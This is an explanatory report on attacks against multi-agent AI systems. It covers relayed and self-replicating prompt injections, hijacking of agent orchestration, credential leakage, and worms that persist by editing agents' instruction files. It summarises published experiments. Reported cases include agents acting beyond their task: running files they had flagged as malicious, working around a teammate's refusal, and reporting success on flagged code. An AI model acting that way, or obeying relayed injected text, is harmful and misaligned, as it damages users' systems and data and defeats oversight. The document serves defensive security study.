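# Multi-Agent Communication Channels as an Attack Surface: How Injected Instructions and Credentials Pass Between AI Agents

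## How AI agents in a team exchange messages and credentials

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and pass each other messages, files and access rights to complete it. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that such systems already run in supply chains, finance and mobile phones, though the foundation hosts the relevant technical standards and has an interest in their success. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The notice from CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, lists privilege escalation (gaining rights that nobody meant to grant) among the risks of autonomous, interconnected agents.

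Much of the danger in a team of AI agents comes from the messages they send each other, which can contain instructions written by an outsider or passwords the recipient should not have.

### What an agent is and what it reads

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. An ordinary program sends the model a block of text, and the model returns more text. If that text contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the block and sends the whole block back. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents also have a memory, a store of earlier work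 from which the program can fetch passages later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with a bare language model, which has no loop, tools or memory and simply takes one input and gives one output.

This block of text is the agent's context window. A software-repair agent's window would typically hold the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task, the agent's own earlier output, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and any messages from other agents. All of this text, whoever wrote it, can influence what the model produces next. Each agent in a team usually has its own window, so what one agent has read affects another only if it is passed on.

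A model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's bug report as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), though a person would easily tell them apart. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more weight, but the markers belong to the same sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the difficulty of separating instructions from other text to how a model works. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate way of processing instructions.

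Older systems also mixed data with commands. Telephone exchanges once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch, and that Signaling System 7, a standard by the 1980s, gave control commands their own channel. Databases had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database treat a submitted value as a value, whatever it contains.

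David C doubts that language models will get such a cure. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking untrusted text all try to add a distinction between trusted and untrusted text to a mechanism that has none, and he thinks complete mitigation may never come. This is one engineer's unproven forecast, but it is harder to dismiss than a complaint about a particular filter because it is based on how models work.

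### Prompt injection against a single agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is direct when the attacker puts the text straight into the agent's input, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document.

Suppose a recruiter's agent scores job applications by judging whether each CV meets the requirements. An applicant can add a hidden line to their CV that tells the model to ignore the recruiter's instruction and recommend them. David C uses this example, and *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses nearly the same one, dividing the model's input into a trusted prompt from the system and untrusted data from outside. The applicant's line is in the data field but may override the prompt, even though the applicant has no account on the recruiter's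 system.

Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion tools. In the later EchoLeak case, as Kim and colleagues describe it, a malicious document in a company email led a single agent to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. That agent read text from strangers, had access to private data, and could send data out. An obvious precaution is to split these three capabilities among different agents, but whether that works depends on what the agents then send each other.

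### The channels between agents

In most teams, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others. It may start new agents to handle them. When one agent starts another, the first is the parent and the second is the subagent. Spawning means starting a subagent, which includes choosing the context, tools and credentials it receives. A channel is any path by which content from one agent reaches another.

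The simplest channel is the direct message, which a sender addresses to a named recipient. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes a simple version. Each agent has a mailbox file on the user's disk. A sender adds a message to the recipient's file, and the software delivers it without the recipient having to ask. Any team member can message any other by name. The recipient also gets a notice that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user. No agent can approve a permission request on the user's behalf.

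Messages that cross from one company's software to another's need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets independent agents discover each other, delegate tasks and return results.

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) makes the same distinction between A2A and MCP, both of which have been hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation since August 2026. In practice, one agent often uses both. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes an orchestrator that queries its company's databases over MCP and delegates billing over A2A to an agent at a different organisation. An A2A message consists of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data (Ghumare, *A2A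 v1.0*, 2026). The remote agent returns the finished product as an "artifact". The sender can see the task's progress but not the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. This restriction is deliberate and protects trade secrets, but it also creates weaknesses.

A message bus is shared software that receives messages from agents and delivers them to others. Typically, an agent posts a message under a topic, such as "build finished", and the bus copies it to every agent that subscribes to that topic. The sender may not know who the subscribers are, and one message can enter a dozen context windows at once. Claude Code's teams have no such broadcast, so an agent must send a separate message to each recipient to reach the whole team.

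Agents that share memory can exchange messages without being active at the same time. Several agents write to a common store, and the software later retrieves the passages that best match the current task, often by similarity of meaning. According to Chu, if an agent with long-term memory retrieves a malicious document during a routine web search, the document can alter what the agent remembers and influence an unrelated session weeks later. When several agents draw on the same store, that session may belong to a different agent.

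Agents also exchange messages through shared files, such as source code, logs, working documents and to-do lists. These channels are easier to overlook, since few people think of a folder of source code as a messaging system. In Claude Code, the lead agent writes tasks into a list, and a teammate that has finished its work claims the next free one. Any text in the list therefore becomes an assignment for the agent that claims it.

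The briefing is the text that a parent agent gives a subagent when spawning it. A new Claude Code teammate receives the lead's description of its task, along with the project's standing instructions and tool connections, but not the lead's conversation so far. Other designs pass on more context, which has its own risks. Even a short briefing has unusual influence because it may be the subagent's only evidence of what the user wants. In that case, if an outsider's text has been inserted into the briefing, the subagent has no original request to compare it with.

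Results travel in the opposite direction. When a Claude Code teammate finishes and stops, the software automatically sends the lead a notification containing the teammate's final answer. The lead then decides what to do next based partly on that answer. So even an agent that only fetches information adds text to the lead's context window.

### Credentials and borrowed authority

A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. In Ghumare's A2A example, a remote agent reports progress to an address that the client has registered, and the request includes a header line containing the word "Bearer" and the token. Anyone who copied that line could present the token as their own.

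Credentials move through a team in several ways. A parent agent can give one to a subagent when spawning it. The surrounding software can also attach one to a request, outside the message text. Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A does this, with authentication at each hop. A2A also lets a remote agent pause mid-task to ask for fresh authentication, so a request for access is routine and may not arouse suspicion. Finally, a person or program can write a credential as text in a message, file or log.

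If the key stays in the surrounding software, it never enters a context window and the model cannot repeat it. This guards against theft but not misuse, because every tool call the model makes still runs with the key's authority.

Security engineers call this misuse the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a program that has it to act on their behalf. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program but can only limit the damage from it in a model. TechInformed reports that the six agencies' guidance also includes a confused deputy scenario and warns that an agent with excessive rights can amplify a single compromise.

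### A team of four

Consider a team of four agents that maintains a piece of public software.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Secret it holds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reader | Bug reports, which anyone may post | Write summaries for the orchestrator | None |
| Orchestrator | The owner's requests and the other agents' results | Assign tasks and spawn agents | None |
| Coder | Tasks from the orchestrator and the source code | Run commands in a shell, a text interface to the operating system | None |
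| Deployer | Release orders from the orchestrator and the coder's finished work | Put a new version on the live server | The deployment key |

Suppose a stranger posts a bug report containing an instruction to run a certain command. The reader can't run it because it has no shell. If the report asks for the deployment key instead, the reader has neither the key nor anywhere to send it. This design satisfies a rule that David C quotes with approval from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Anyone may post a bug report, and the reader can do almost nothing. An auditor who examined only the reader would find little to object to.

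A stranger's command can pass through the team without any agent using a tool it was not supposed to have. The reader summarises the report and includes the command as a step needed to reproduce the fault. The orchestrator, which has never seen the report, copies that step into a task for the coder, which runs the command in its shell. The command may instead change the source code, in which case the coder reports the repair as complete, the orchestrator orders a release, and the deployer publishes the stranger's change with a valid key.

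If one agent did all four jobs, the stranger's text would sit in the same context window as everything else the agent was working on. In the team, the command takes two messages to get from the reader to the coder, and two more follow before the deployer acts. This separation helps because any agent along the way may drop or refuse the instruction. But the Willison–Bista rule no longer holds for the team as a whole, because a stranger's words can reach an agent with a shell. Checking each agent separately will not reveal this.

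### Two ways to fail, and who can cause them

Two things can go wrong on such a path. An integrity failure occurs when an instruction from someone without authority reaches an agent that acts on it, as the stranger's command reached the coder. A confidentiality failure occurs when a secret reaches an agent that should not have it, for example when the deployment key appears in the coder's context window. Kim and colleagues define integrity and confidentiality for agents in similar terms. Their definition of integrity includes keeping malicious instructions from manipulating an agent into unintended actions, and their definition of confidentiality covers API keys and other credentials as well as users' private data.

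A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss a message that contains a key but no instruction, and a harmful instruction may not contain any secrets. An attacker can also combine the two by injecting an instruction for an agent to reveal the credentials it holds.

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access to an agent: external ones who can only plant content, user-level ones who can write to its input, and internal ones who can reach its components. In a team, where one agent's output is another's input, it helps to separate four positions:

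- The author of outside content writes something that an agent will read, and has no other access. Anyone who posts a bug report is in this position. Kim and colleagues consider it the most constrained kind of attacker and a highly realistic one.
- The controller of one agent decides what that agent sends. The controller may have broken into the agent or may simply own it, since an A2A partner often belongs to another company. Towards the neighbouring agents this is roughly a user-level attacker. Chu warns that a compromised subagent can spread malicious intent through a whole network by way of trust between peers. The survey counts this among its production incidents, but the wording describes what can happen and gives no dated case.
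- The intermediary on the channel stands between sender and recipient and can read, alter or withhold what passes. It may run the message bus, or it may be an agent in the middle of a chain of delegation. Lotfi and colleagues assume an adversary of the latter kind who is fully authenticated and breaks none of the protocol's rules.
- The passive recipient sends nothing and only reads what arrives, through a shared log, say, or a subscription to a topic on the bus.

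One attacker may hold several of these positions at once, but confidentiality can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a release fails, and the deployer sends the orchestrator the complete error log, which happens to contain the deployment key. This is exposure, the presence of sensitive data in a channel. When the orchestrator forwards the log to the coder to fix the fault, the exposure becomes leakage, because the coder has no authority to hold the key. Each message was a reasonable way to get the work done, but the key is now in the coder's context window, where an attacker could get at it by putting an instruction in a later bug report.

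## How an injected instruction passes from one agent to another

In a relay, one agent passes another an instruction that came from injected text. In the four-agent team, the stranger's command reaches the coder after two messages, and by then its wording and apparent author have changed.

### The stranger's command, step by step

Suppose a bug report in a public tracker describes a crash and asks whoever investigates it to run an attached script. At this point anyone can see that the request comes from an account nobody on the project knows, and a filter on outside input can examine its full text.

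The command can enter the reader's summary in two ways. The reader's model may follow the injected text, for instance by describing the script as a mandatory step. Or the reader may summarize the report accurately and mention the script because bug reports usually explain how to reproduce the fault. In that second case the injection has not changed the reader's behaviour, so the reader would pass a test of its resistance to prompt injection.

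When the reader agent summarizes a message, it writes new text under its own name. "An unknown user asks us to run this script" may become "the crash occurs when the attached script runs", which is shorter and reads like a finding. At this step the team loses the script's provenance, the record of where it originally came from. The orchestrator receives the summary as an answer to its own question from one of its own agents. Unless the summary says that the script came from an unknown user, nothing in the orchestrator's context window links the script to that user.

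The orchestrator turns the finding into an order for the coder to run the script, confirm the crash and fix the fault. The coder then runs the script with permissions that the stranger did not have.

| Stage | What the text has become | Apparent author |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Bug report | A request to run a script | An unknown account |
| Reader's summary | A finding about when the crash occurs | The reader |
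| Orchestrator's task | An order to run the script | The orchestrator |
| Coder's tool call | A command in the shell | The coder |

Agents can pass along an outsider's injected text in the normal course of their work, so unlike a self-replicating injection, the text doesn't need to contain instructions to copy it.

A filter on outside input checks the report once, before the reader opens it. If the report gets through, the filter doesn't check any later messages, because they all start inside the team. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) calls attacks between agents invisible to perimeter defences for this reason. Moving the filter to the link between the orchestrator and the coder has limited benefit, because many filters look for orders in places that should contain only data, and a task for the coder should contain orders. The summary has probably also dropped any wording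 that might have revealed the attacker, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions.

Asking each agent to write down its sources would not fully solve this, since a model's account of its sources can be wrong even without an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 recorded runs of AI agents on ordinary research and programming tasks. In one run, an agent attributed its conclusion to an internal investigation by its search agent, but the record contains no call to that agent. An orchestrator that received this message would have been given a false source for the claim.

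### How far the instruction travels

Bappy and colleagues also built a pipeline of ten agents to measure how far injected content gets. An orchestrator and a planner divided the task among two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic then checked the work, a summariser wrote the answer, and a validator checked it. The team ran the pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, changing only the model.

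One attack, the most similar to the bug report, planted instructions in a page that a researcher agent would retrieve. It counted as a success if the content passed through at least two hand-overs without any agent flagging it, which happened in 61 to 72% of runs, depending on the model. The content typically passed through four to six hand-overs. Without an attack, the pipeline got 80% of its tasks right. After a successful injection of this kind, it recovered less than 10% of the time.

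This pipeline already had three agents that checked the others' work. The validator and the critic mainly looked for consistency, and the reviewer compared the work with the plan. A false statement that every earlier agent has repeated is consistent, and it may also fit the plan if the planner has repeated it. Another checking agent would catch the injection only if it went back to the retrieved page and asked whether anyone with authority had written the instruction.

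Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the pipeline's structure and not from the model. Their measurements partly support this. For each of their four attacks, changing the model moved the success rate by at most 11 percentage points, while the rates for different attacks ranged from 61 to 86%. (They call injection through retrieved pages the most effective of the four, although the rates they give for it are the lowest.) Their mathematical argument is weaker. They define success as the failure of a check on messages between agents, and the pipeline performs no such checks, so their formula doesn't depend on the model. In practice, a model can stop the attack by ignoring the planted text when it first reads it, and the injection failed in roughly a third of the runs. They also tested only three models, which is too few to show that no model would do much better.

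### Hijacking the order in which agents are called

An orchestrator chooses the next agent partly by using status reports, such as error messages and notes on progress. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that an outsider can supply a fake report. They distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the operational information that guides what the team does next. A security review might check the data thoroughly and still leave the metadata open to tampering by outsiders.

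One formal definition of the attack treats a team of agents as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A run of the team is a trace, an ordered list of actions in which the output of each action helps determine the next. The attacker supplies a document and does not need to control any agent at the start. The attack succeeds if, after an agent processes the document, the rest of the trace consists of actions the attacker specified.

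In the simplest example, a user asks the team to show the contents of a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds text that imitates an access error and claims that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. The agent returns this text as its result. To fulfill the user's request, the orchestrator then calls the agent that can run code. The program in the file opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the user's machine.

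The loss of provenance is subtler here than with the bug report. The whole team may have a record that the file came from outside, but that record doesn't show that the "error" is part of the file and not a message from the operating system.

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, which are open-source frameworks for building agent teams. In AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: a fixed rotation, an orchestrator, and an orchestrator that also kept a written ledger of the task. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

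The main experiment used a web page that led the team of agents to download and run a malicious file. For comparison, the researchers tried three known wordings for indirect prompt injection and also had the user openly ask for the malicious action. The table gives the attack success rates that Triedman and colleagues report, meaning the share of attempts in which the malicious code ran.

| Framework and way of choosing the next agent | Web page with a false error | Known injection wordings | Open request from the user |
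| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, orchestrator with ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator alone | 64% | No figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages in the first column are best read as approximate, because they differ from the plain means of the individual models' rates. Those means would run from about 49% to 77%. The individual rates vary far more. MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash ran the code in 2% of attempts, and AutoGen's fixed rotation with GPT-4o-mini ran it every time.

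Teams based on GPT-4o showed the most striking difference between direct requests and injected ones. When the user openly asked for the malicious action, these teams refused 72% of the time and never ran the code. When the same kind of code arrived through the web page, they ran it in 58 to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework.

Hijacking is a form of indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, because the false error arrives in content that an agent reads, though Triedman and colleagues argue from these results that it is a different threat. The injections that failed almost completely used only three older wordings. The false error report changed the wording and also targeted the coordination between agents, and the researchers did not try it on a single agent with all the same tools. Their experiment therefore shows that a team of agents can resist crude orders and still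 act on a plausible status report, but it doesn't show how much of the attack's success depends on there being several agents.

The success rate also depended on how the attack reached the agents. Attacks through a file already on the user's machine succeeded in 58 to 77% of attempts in AutoGen and Crew AI but only 3% in MetaGPT. In AutoGen, attacks through a page that contained both the false error and the malicious program succeeded in about a fifth of attempts, and attacks through a screenshot of the text succeeded in about a third.

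The researchers also tried to steal data in Crew AI, which required the agents to assemble a profile of the user, download a program and use it to send the profile away. Success rates ranged from 3 to 65%. With the same subagents, the attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini in every comparison. Triedman and colleagues suggest that better orchestrators complete long attacks more reliably, just as they do other long tasks. If they are right, a stronger model would make relayed instructions more dangerous unless it is also better at recognising them.

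### When one agent refuses and the team carries on

A single agent's refusal usually stops a request, but in a team, the orchestrator may treat the refusal like any other failed step and look for another way to finish the task. Triedman and colleagues found several examples of this in their logs.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and that nobody should execute it. The code-running agent received the warning along with the code and executed the code anyway.

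In one Crew AI run, the team recognised that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It created a dummy file and read that, but this did not fulfil the user's request, so the team went back and ran the original file. In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and put warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

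Triedman and colleagues do not say how often this happens, so these cases only show that it can. The cases also suggest why training each agent to refuse may not be enough. A refusal protects the team only if it reaches the orchestrator, which decides what to do next, and the orchestrator treats it as a reason to stop. The orchestrator may instead treat the refusal like an error message, since both mean that the step did not work, and try something else. Its ability to do this after a failure is also much of what makes a team useful.

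In one AutoGen run, the user asked a team of agents about a harmless file in the same folder as several attack files. After finishing the task, the team explored the folder on its own, opened one of the attack files and ran it.

### Whether models obey other agents more readily

An agent may follow a relayed instruction because it no longer shows where it came from and has lost its suspicious wording, or because models give requests from other AI agents more weight than requests from people or documents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second explanation, which it calls inter-agent trust.

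They tested 18 models available in July 2025 in three small applications:

- In the direct attack, the prompt itself told an agent with access to a terminal to install malware. This worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%).
- In the document attack, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document containing the same instruction in white text on a white background. This worked on 15 models (83.3%).
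- In the peer attack, the agent that retrieved the document had no terminal but could send requests to another agent that did. This worked on all 18 models.

Three models had resisted the document attack: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. The Llama 4 version had also resisted the direct attack, but all three installed the malware in the peer attack. The user also received a correct answer to the original question, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

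These percentages count models, not attempts. The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and classed a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model compromised once in 18 runs therefore counts the same as one compromised every time. The breakdown by prompt is more informative. In the peer attack, one version had a 100% success rate across the models, while the best version in the document attack reached 78%. The peer route therefore seems to have been easier, at least in this set-up.

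It is much less clear that trust between agents explains the difference. Lupinacci and colleagues say they kept the agents' internal structure the same, so that mutual trust was the only relevant factor. But the second agent's role was also different. Its only job was to execute the instructions it received and return the output, whereas the agent in the document attack was answering a user's question when it encountered an unexpected command.

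The message also changed between agents. The hidden text in the document used false urgency and orders to ignore what the agent knew to get it to comply, but the calling agent passed on only the command. A model that had refused because the document looked manipulative would have found no manipulation in its peer's request. The same thing happened with the bug report, where the summary left out the suspicious parts and kept the harmful part.

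A further experiment is evidence against a general tendency to obey peers. The researchers gave three models a tool that could only run a network test called ping. In the direct and document attacks, all three still ran the malicious command by passing the tool an address with the command attached. In the peer attack, none did, because the second agent kept only the address it needed. If models simply obeyed other agents, the peer attack should have worked at least as well as the others. When the researchers switched to a tool that could launch other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three models.

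All of these results fit a simpler explanation than trust between agents, which is that an agent built to carry out requests will usually carry out a plainly worded one if its tools allow it, whoever sent it. Testing for trust would require sending the same message to the same agent and changing only the stated sender, which Lupinacci and colleagues did not do. They also gave the agents only minimal security instructions, to measure the models' default behavior, so a deployed team of agents might well do better.

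Developers can also set rules limiting what a message from another agent may authorise. Claude Code marks messages from other agents with a notice and bans agents from approving permission requests for the user. Together, these measures should prevent a relayed request from being treated as the user's consent. But the notice identifies only the last sender. In the bug-report example, that is the orchestrator, which is authorised to assign tasks, so the coder could identify the sender correctly without having any information about the stranger.

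### Which route into a team works best

Paul and Nandy compared a wider range of attack routes. They built a team of six agents to analyse company filings, with an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, each with 50 different texts, and rewrote texts that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if it made the target agent do something outside its permitted scope.

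| Route | Types of attack | Range of success rates | Average |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| User input | 3 | 16–22% | 19% |
| Tool outputs, including retrieved documents | 4 | 38–48% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 26–36% | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 24–32% | 28% |

Paul and Nandy tested each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates. The figures therefore describe a persistent attacker who meets the weakest of three older models, and that model need not be the same one in every row. The agents' standing instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests. (Four further defences cut the overall rate from 31.2 to 4.2%.)

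The lower rate for messages between agents appears to contradict Lupinacci and colleagues, who found injection through a peer agent more effective than injection through a document. Paul and Nandy do not test why the rate is lower in their team of agents, but their set-up suggests several possible reasons.

Much of the gap between the average success rates of attacks through messages and attacks through tool outputs may reflect how hard the orchestrator was to fool. Attacks aimed only at the orchestrator succeeded 16 to 32% of the time across all routes. Two of the four message attacks targeted only the orchestrator, and they succeeded 26 and 28% of the time. The other two could target any agent and reached 34 and 36%, close to the 38% of the weakest attack through tool outputs. The attacks through tool outputs were aimed mainly at agents that have to process large amounts of varied outside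 text, where an instruction is easy to hide.

The average also gives equal weight to attacks that work differently. One attack in the message group floods the recipient with text until its standing instructions fall out of its context window, which has little in common with disguising a command as a finding.

It is also unclear where the count starts. Paul and Nandy assume an attacker who controls only outside content, but they describe some of the message attacks as coming from an agent that is already compromised. If the 31% covers the whole path from the outside text, it also counts the attempts that failed at the first agent. With a first step that succeeds 43% of the time, the second would then have to succeed about 72% of the time, making it the easier of the two. If the 31% covers only the second step, the whole path would succeed about 13% of the time. Both calculations are rough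 because they combine rates from different attacks and possibly different models, but the same 31% could mean that a relay is quite likely or quite unlikely to succeed.

The two studies also measured different things. Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether an agent built to run commands would ever run a harmful one, while Paul and Nandy measured how often agents with narrower roles acted outside those roles. An agent's role seems to matter at least as much as whether the text came from another agent or a document.

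### Tests on commercial systems

The experiments so far used agent teams that researchers had built from frameworks. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for running agent teams. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI systems. Its researchers attacked a sample application that Amazon provides for training, in which a supervisor agent directs three others that handle energy forecasts, solar panels and peak loads.

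The attacker in this test was a legitimate user of the application's chat window. The researchers first worked out how the application distributed requests, then got the supervisor to describe the other agents despite instructions not to disclose them. They could then write requests that the supervisor would send to a chosen agent, and they told the supervisor to pass on their text exactly as written. This let them extract descriptions of the agents' instructions and tools, and get the solar panel agent to file a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits.

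Paraphrasing hides the stranger's text in the bug-report example, but it can also ruin an attack that depends on exact wording. An attacker who can get the supervisor to forward the text unchanged avoids this problem, but a filter may then recognise the text.

Unit 42 had switched off Bedrock's guardrails and early check on user input for its attacks. When the researchers turned on the guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had shown, and they reported no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The conditions favoured the filter, because the attacker's words entered through the chat window, where the guardrail could examine them in full. We cannot infer from this result how the guardrail would handle an attack written to evade it, or a command that another agent had already rewritten as a routine task.

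In October 2026, press reports described findings by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, in systems connected to large organisations. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government had over the previous five months acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP.

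Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. The attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the software's assumptions about trust between protocols, and reaches a capability available only through another. For example, an application might use MCP to give an agent a task, and that agent might pass a malicious instruction to a second agent over A2A. Each protocol controls its own access, but the permission attached to the original request may be lost between them. Infobae adds that such an attack is hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

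Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disagrees that protocol pivoting is a new class of attack. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that he considers it essentially a kind of prompt injection.

The attack begins with an outsider's text, and changing the protocol does not alter that. The most serious flaw in the reports, with a severity score of 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox followed redirects without properly checking whether they led to internal network addresses, so an attacker could make it send requests to systems that were unreachable from outside. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery and have known how to prevent it for many years. Google fixed it by restricting which addresses the toolbox could contact, without changing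 any model. The flaw at Rapid7, which the company fixed in September, scored only 2.7.

These details confirm weaknesses in the software around the agents. They provide much less evidence of instructions passing through a chain of agents, which is what would make protocol pivoting distinctive. The term also covers failures that need different fixes. Google's fix stops the toolbox from reaching internal addresses, but it would not stop one agent from passing an injected instruction to another.

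Describing the whole attack as prompt injection leaves out the handoff between protocols, which is the part a defender can most easily change. When an agent receives a task over MCP and delegates it over A2A, the software between them can pass on a record of who made the original request and what that person is allowed to do. Without that record, the receiving agent can judge the request only by the last sender's name.

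## Injected instructions that replicate across many agents

In a relay, an instruction reaches a second agent because the first agent's job includes passing on information. A replicating injection also instructs the agent to copy the injected text into whatever it sends or writes next. Every recipient that complies becomes a sender, so the attacker has to reach only one agent and doesn't need to know which others it is connected to. Researchers borrow terms from epidemics to describe this. An infected agent has taken up the text and can pass it on, and each new infection along a chain is a hop.

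In the four-agent team, replication would add little to the attack because the orchestrator already turns the stranger's command into a task for the coder. Replication matters more among agents without a shared orchestrator, such as assistants belonging to different people who share a group chat or folder.

### Early experiments with a line of agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early account of injected instructions replicating within a team of agents. They credit Cohen and colleagues with an earlier worm that spread between different users' email assistants. Lee and Tiwari built a line of agents in which the first read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined the answer. The injected text made each agent drop its own task, do something suited to its role and copy the text to the next agent. In the data-theft version, the text also included a running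 note where one agent could add private data for a later agent to send out.

The researchers compared the replicating injection with a simpler one that told the first agent to pass a single instruction to the second but did not replicate. When all agents could see the full message history, the replicating version's success rate at spreading scams, malicious links and manipulated content was 14% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, the replicating version did about 20% worse than it had with the full history, but the simpler version rarely got past the second agent. The simpler version was better at data theft when more than three agents shared the full history, by about 8% on average, probably because the replicating version made each agent copy a long text, which gave it another chance to make a mistake.

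GPT-4o was easier to exploit than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of failed attacks, GPT-4o ignored 66% of replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%, but these percentages appear to show why attacks failed, not how often. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed by garbling the copy or doing nothing. As in the data-theft tests by Triedman and colleagues, the stronger model carried out the attack more reliably, though both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now obsolete.

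Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the infection reached every agent by about the fifth turn in a town of 10 and by about the eleventh in a town of 50. If each agent meets one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting every agent would take at least four turns in a town of 10 and six in a town of 50.

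Two conditions helped the spread. The researchers started the infection by overwriting one agent's standing instructions, which an outsider usually can't do. The injected text also inflated its own rating in the agents' memory system, which retrieved only the three memories with the highest scores for importance, recency and relevance. Without the inflated rating, the infection died out after about three turns. An infected agent can infect others only while its software keeps putting the text back into its context window.

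### AgentWorm and the agents that keep the text

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent continuously and connects it to chat services. OpenClaw loads each agent's files of standing instructions into the context window at the start of every session, without checking who wrote them. The agent can edit these files, so if a stranger's message persuades it to add the message's instructions to them, OpenClaw will load those instructions in later sessions too.

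The researchers ran copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected only by a simulated chat channel. A trial succeeded if the target agent saved the injected text, carried out a harmful action after a restart, and then included the text in a reply to a harmless message. The researchers tested every combination of three ways of delivering the text (a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace and a direct chat message), three harmful actions and five models. They ran each combination 50 times, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

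| Model | Saved the text | Carried out the action | Passed the text on | All three |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Most failures came at the first stage. On average, the agent did not save the text in 23% of trials, often because the model refused to change its own configuration. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in many trials but then blocked the harmful command after the restart.

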